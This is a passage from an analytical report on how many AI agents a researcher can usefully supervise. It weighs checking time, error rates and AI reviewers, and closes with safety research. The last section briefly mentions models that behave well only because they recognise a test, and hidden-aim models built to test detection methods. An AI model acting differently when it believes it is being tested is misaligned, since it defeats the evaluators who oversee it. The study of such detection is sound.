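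Running time and spending include failed and abandoned attempts, so they don't show how much of the agents' work researchers used. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. TechRadar cautions that such increases in activity are not independent evidence of faster scientific progress.

### How developers direct their agents

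Professional developers in 2025 mostly gave agents far less freedom. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each between August and October, and surveyed 99 others. Four of the developers they watched and 31 of those they surveyed used more than one agent, some to work on several tasks in parallel and others to combine agents with different strengths.

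The developers the researchers watched typically had an agent carry out about two steps per prompt. Two wrote plans of more than 70 steps with an agent's help, but never let it carry out more than six steps at a time. Nine developers working in their own field reviewed every change. Three working outside theirs didn't always read the code, but watched the agent's decisions closely and tested the program. No survey respondent thought agents were suitable for completely autonomous work.

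Supervision this close leaves little time to direct other agents. If an agent works alone for five minutes and its supervisor then needs five minutes to read the changes, fan-out is 2 before accounting for lost context. The survey recruited developers through AI projects on GitHub, so it probably overrepresents enthusiasts, and the average developer may have used even fewer agents. But the models they used were much weaker than those of late 2026, so these habits may be out of date.

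Developers' accounts in the study vary a lot. One said that agents had helped him move a program to React, a toolkit for web interfaces, in three days instead of about two weeks. He didn't think anyone had found a bug since. Another said he had asked an agent about thirty times for an animated banner and never got what he wanted. A third warned that unless instructions stay specific, fixing an agent's mistakes can take longer than the agent saved. These are recollections without a measured comparison, so they are weak evidence of what developers can usually achieve.

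*One Developer Is All You Need* reports a more detailed case from August and September 2025 at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. One engineer with four AI agents built a set of features for a digital signature service. The plan was for four people to spend six three-week sprints on it, but the engineer finished in three sprints, which took 9 person-weeks instead of 72. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes, and testers found one defect after validation.

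Of the four agents, one drew up requirements, one turned them into specifications and two wrote code. They did not work on four separate tasks at once. Only the agent that wrote routine code, such as connections to other systems, worked alone. The engineer closely supervised the agent that wrote the code for business rules, so fan-out was probably nearer two than four.

The engineer's output per hour rose over the project, but each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to deliver. The paper attributes the delivery time to testing windows, accessibility checks and handovers to other people. Those people's time was part of the project's cost, although the headline comparison is with one engineer. The engineer also had four years' experience of the bank's systems. This was a single project, compared with a plan and described by people who took part, so it shows that the arrangement can work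 but gives little idea of how often it would.

None of these studies randomly assigned people different numbers of AI agents. People who run many agents may have tasks that need little attention, or may be better at delegating, so comparing them with people who run few can't show how much the extra agents contribute. A laboratory could randomly assign each researcher a limit of 1, 4 or 16 agents each week, then compare the results they used and the errors found later. The limit would have to include sub-agents, or researchers could get around it by having one agent launch the rest.

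### When checking fills the day

Keeping agents busy is useful only if someone can use what they produce. Suppose each attempt takes *h* hours of a person's time, including briefing and checking, and the person accepts a share *q* of attempts. If that work fills the person's time, the output is

usable results per hour = *q* / *h*

The limit of *q*/*h* usable results an hour does not depend on the number of agents, which matters only while the person still has time to spare. If each agent runs for *r* hours per attempt, *n* agents produce *n*·*q*/(*r* + *h*) usable results an hour until they reach that limit. They reach it at *n* = *r*/*h* + 1, which is the fan-out formula with running time as the neglect time.

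The researcher in the earlier example has tasks that each take her three hours by hand, or half an hour to delegate and check. Suppose each agent attempt takes two hours and succeeds 46% of the time, the success rate at OpenAI in October on tasks of this length. The results below assume she spends an eight-hour day only on supervising and sets failures aside.

| Agents | Attempts per day | Usable results per day |
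|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.4 |

She would finish 2.7 tasks a day by hand, so five agents make her about 2.8 times as productive. Another 11 agents would not increase her output, because she would have no time to read their results.

The number of agents she can use depends on how long they can work alone and on whether she has plenty of tasks that she can abandon when an agent fails. If she has to complete every task and redoes each failure by hand, she finishes about 3.8 tasks a day, the same speedup of 1.42 as in the earlier example. Agents would then run for about seven and a half hours a day in total, so a single agent could do almost all the work.

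### What raises the limit

Longer neglect time alone doesn't increase how much work the researcher gets through. If the agents took four hours per attempt instead of two, she could keep nine of them busy, but she would still check 16 attempts a day. She gains only if the longer runs produce more valuable work that takes no longer to check. For example, an agent that completes a six-hour task in one attempt, with the same success rate and the same half hour of her time, would double her output.

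Automatic scores help more, because they remove failures before anyone has to look at them. Suppose she spends 10 minutes of her half hour on briefing and 20 on checking. If a score rejected every failure, she would spend the 20 minutes only on successes, and her output would rise from 7.4 usable results a day to 11.5.

If the agents could also choose their own attempts, as they did in Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, she would not have to brief them each time. She could then check 24 good results a day, which about 13 agents could produce. However, this calculation leaves out the work of building the score, which took people a lot of time in that study.

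Agents can also review other agents' work. If an AI reviewer catches 80% of the failures and wrongly rejects 10% of the good results, and the researcher checks the work it accepts, her output rises to 9.7 results a day. The reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* missed more than 20% of known bugs, so a catch rate of 80% is slightly optimistic for code and may be very optimistic for research.

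She could save far more time by trusting the reviewer completely. With only the briefing left to do, she would accept about 25 results a day, but about 5 of them would be bad and she would not know which. If the reviewer and the agents shared a misunderstanding, many more could be bad.

### What lowers the limit

Errors the researcher misses can cancel much of the gain. If one accepted result in ten contains an error that later loses her 10 hours, as in the earlier example, her long-run output drops from 7.4 results a day to 3.8. That is still more than the 2.7 she would produce by hand without any such errors.

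Suppose she cuts each check from 20 minutes to 10 to try to keep up with more agents. On days when no old error comes to light, she accepts 11 results instead of 7.4 and appears about four times as productive as someone working by hand. But if the quicker checks let an error into a quarter of the results she accepts, her long-run output drops to 2.5 a day, slightly less than she would produce without agents. Counts of finished tasks would show an improvement until the errors were found.

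Reviewers can gradually come to spend less time on each check. This seems to have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where busier reviewers approved more changes without comment.

Dependent tasks also reduce the number of useful agents. If each experiment in a project depends on the result of the one before, a second agent has nothing to do until the first has finished and someone has checked its work. The second agent could guess the result and start early, but its work is wasted if the guess is wrong. Errors also build up, so if a conclusion needs four separate results and each is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time.

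Olsen and Wood found a similar limit with robots in a maze. When they started all the robots in one corner, most had nowhere useful to go, and fan-out was low even though the users could have handled more robots. They solved this by spreading the robots around the edge. A research team can sometimes avoid the limit by dividing a project into separate questions, but someone then has to combine the answers, and the formula doesn't include that time.

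The limit is lowest when only an expert can judge the result. Suppose an agent works for six days on an open research question and an expert needs two days to review the paper it writes. By the fan-out formula, the expert can keep four such agents busy. If one paper in ten is worth using, the expert spends 20 days reviewing, on average, for each usable paper.

A more selective expert could save some of that time by reading a one-page summary first and rejecting obvious failures within an hour, or by checking the agent's plan on the first day and stopping a bad approach early. Checking plans adds interactions, so she can keep fewer agents busy, but a larger share of their work could be worth reading. In this kind of research, she may therefore get more done by directing two agents well than by directing ten.

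### Two kinds of safety research

AI safety includes both work that a program can score and work that only experts can judge. For example, a program can score each attempt to reduce sycophancy, so many agents can try different training methods at once, and a researcher needs to examine only the best few.

Extra agents help find better methods only while there are new approaches to try. In Anthropic's study, nearly all the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. If that is typical, the fiftieth agent will mostly repeat the others' work, and a researcher could get more from the same computing power by asking for different approaches or building a better test.

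Other questions have no such score. One is how to tell whether a capable model behaves well because it has the aims its developers intended or because it has recognised a test. An agent could write a long argument that some method answers this, but a program can't check whether the argument is sound. An expert has to read each argument closely to find its flaws, so running ten times as many agents would mostly add to the expert's reading.

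Agents can still help with parts of the problem by searching for counterexamples, checking the steps of a proof, or building a small model with a known hidden aim to see whether the proposed method detects it. The expert can check each of these results more quickly than the whole argument. But an expert also has to judge whether the small model resembles the real case, and a team that runs only the experiments it can score may never address the original question.

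The consequences of a wrong answer also differ. People using a model will probably notice if a fix for sycophancy doesn't work, but a mistaken argument that a dangerous model is safe may go unnoticed until the model has done harm. For such arguments, it makes sense to spend longer checking each result and to direct fewer agents.

A laboratory can do more checking of this kind of research by adding qualified people. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. The figure covers all their work, so it doesn't show how much of the added time went into checking agents' work.
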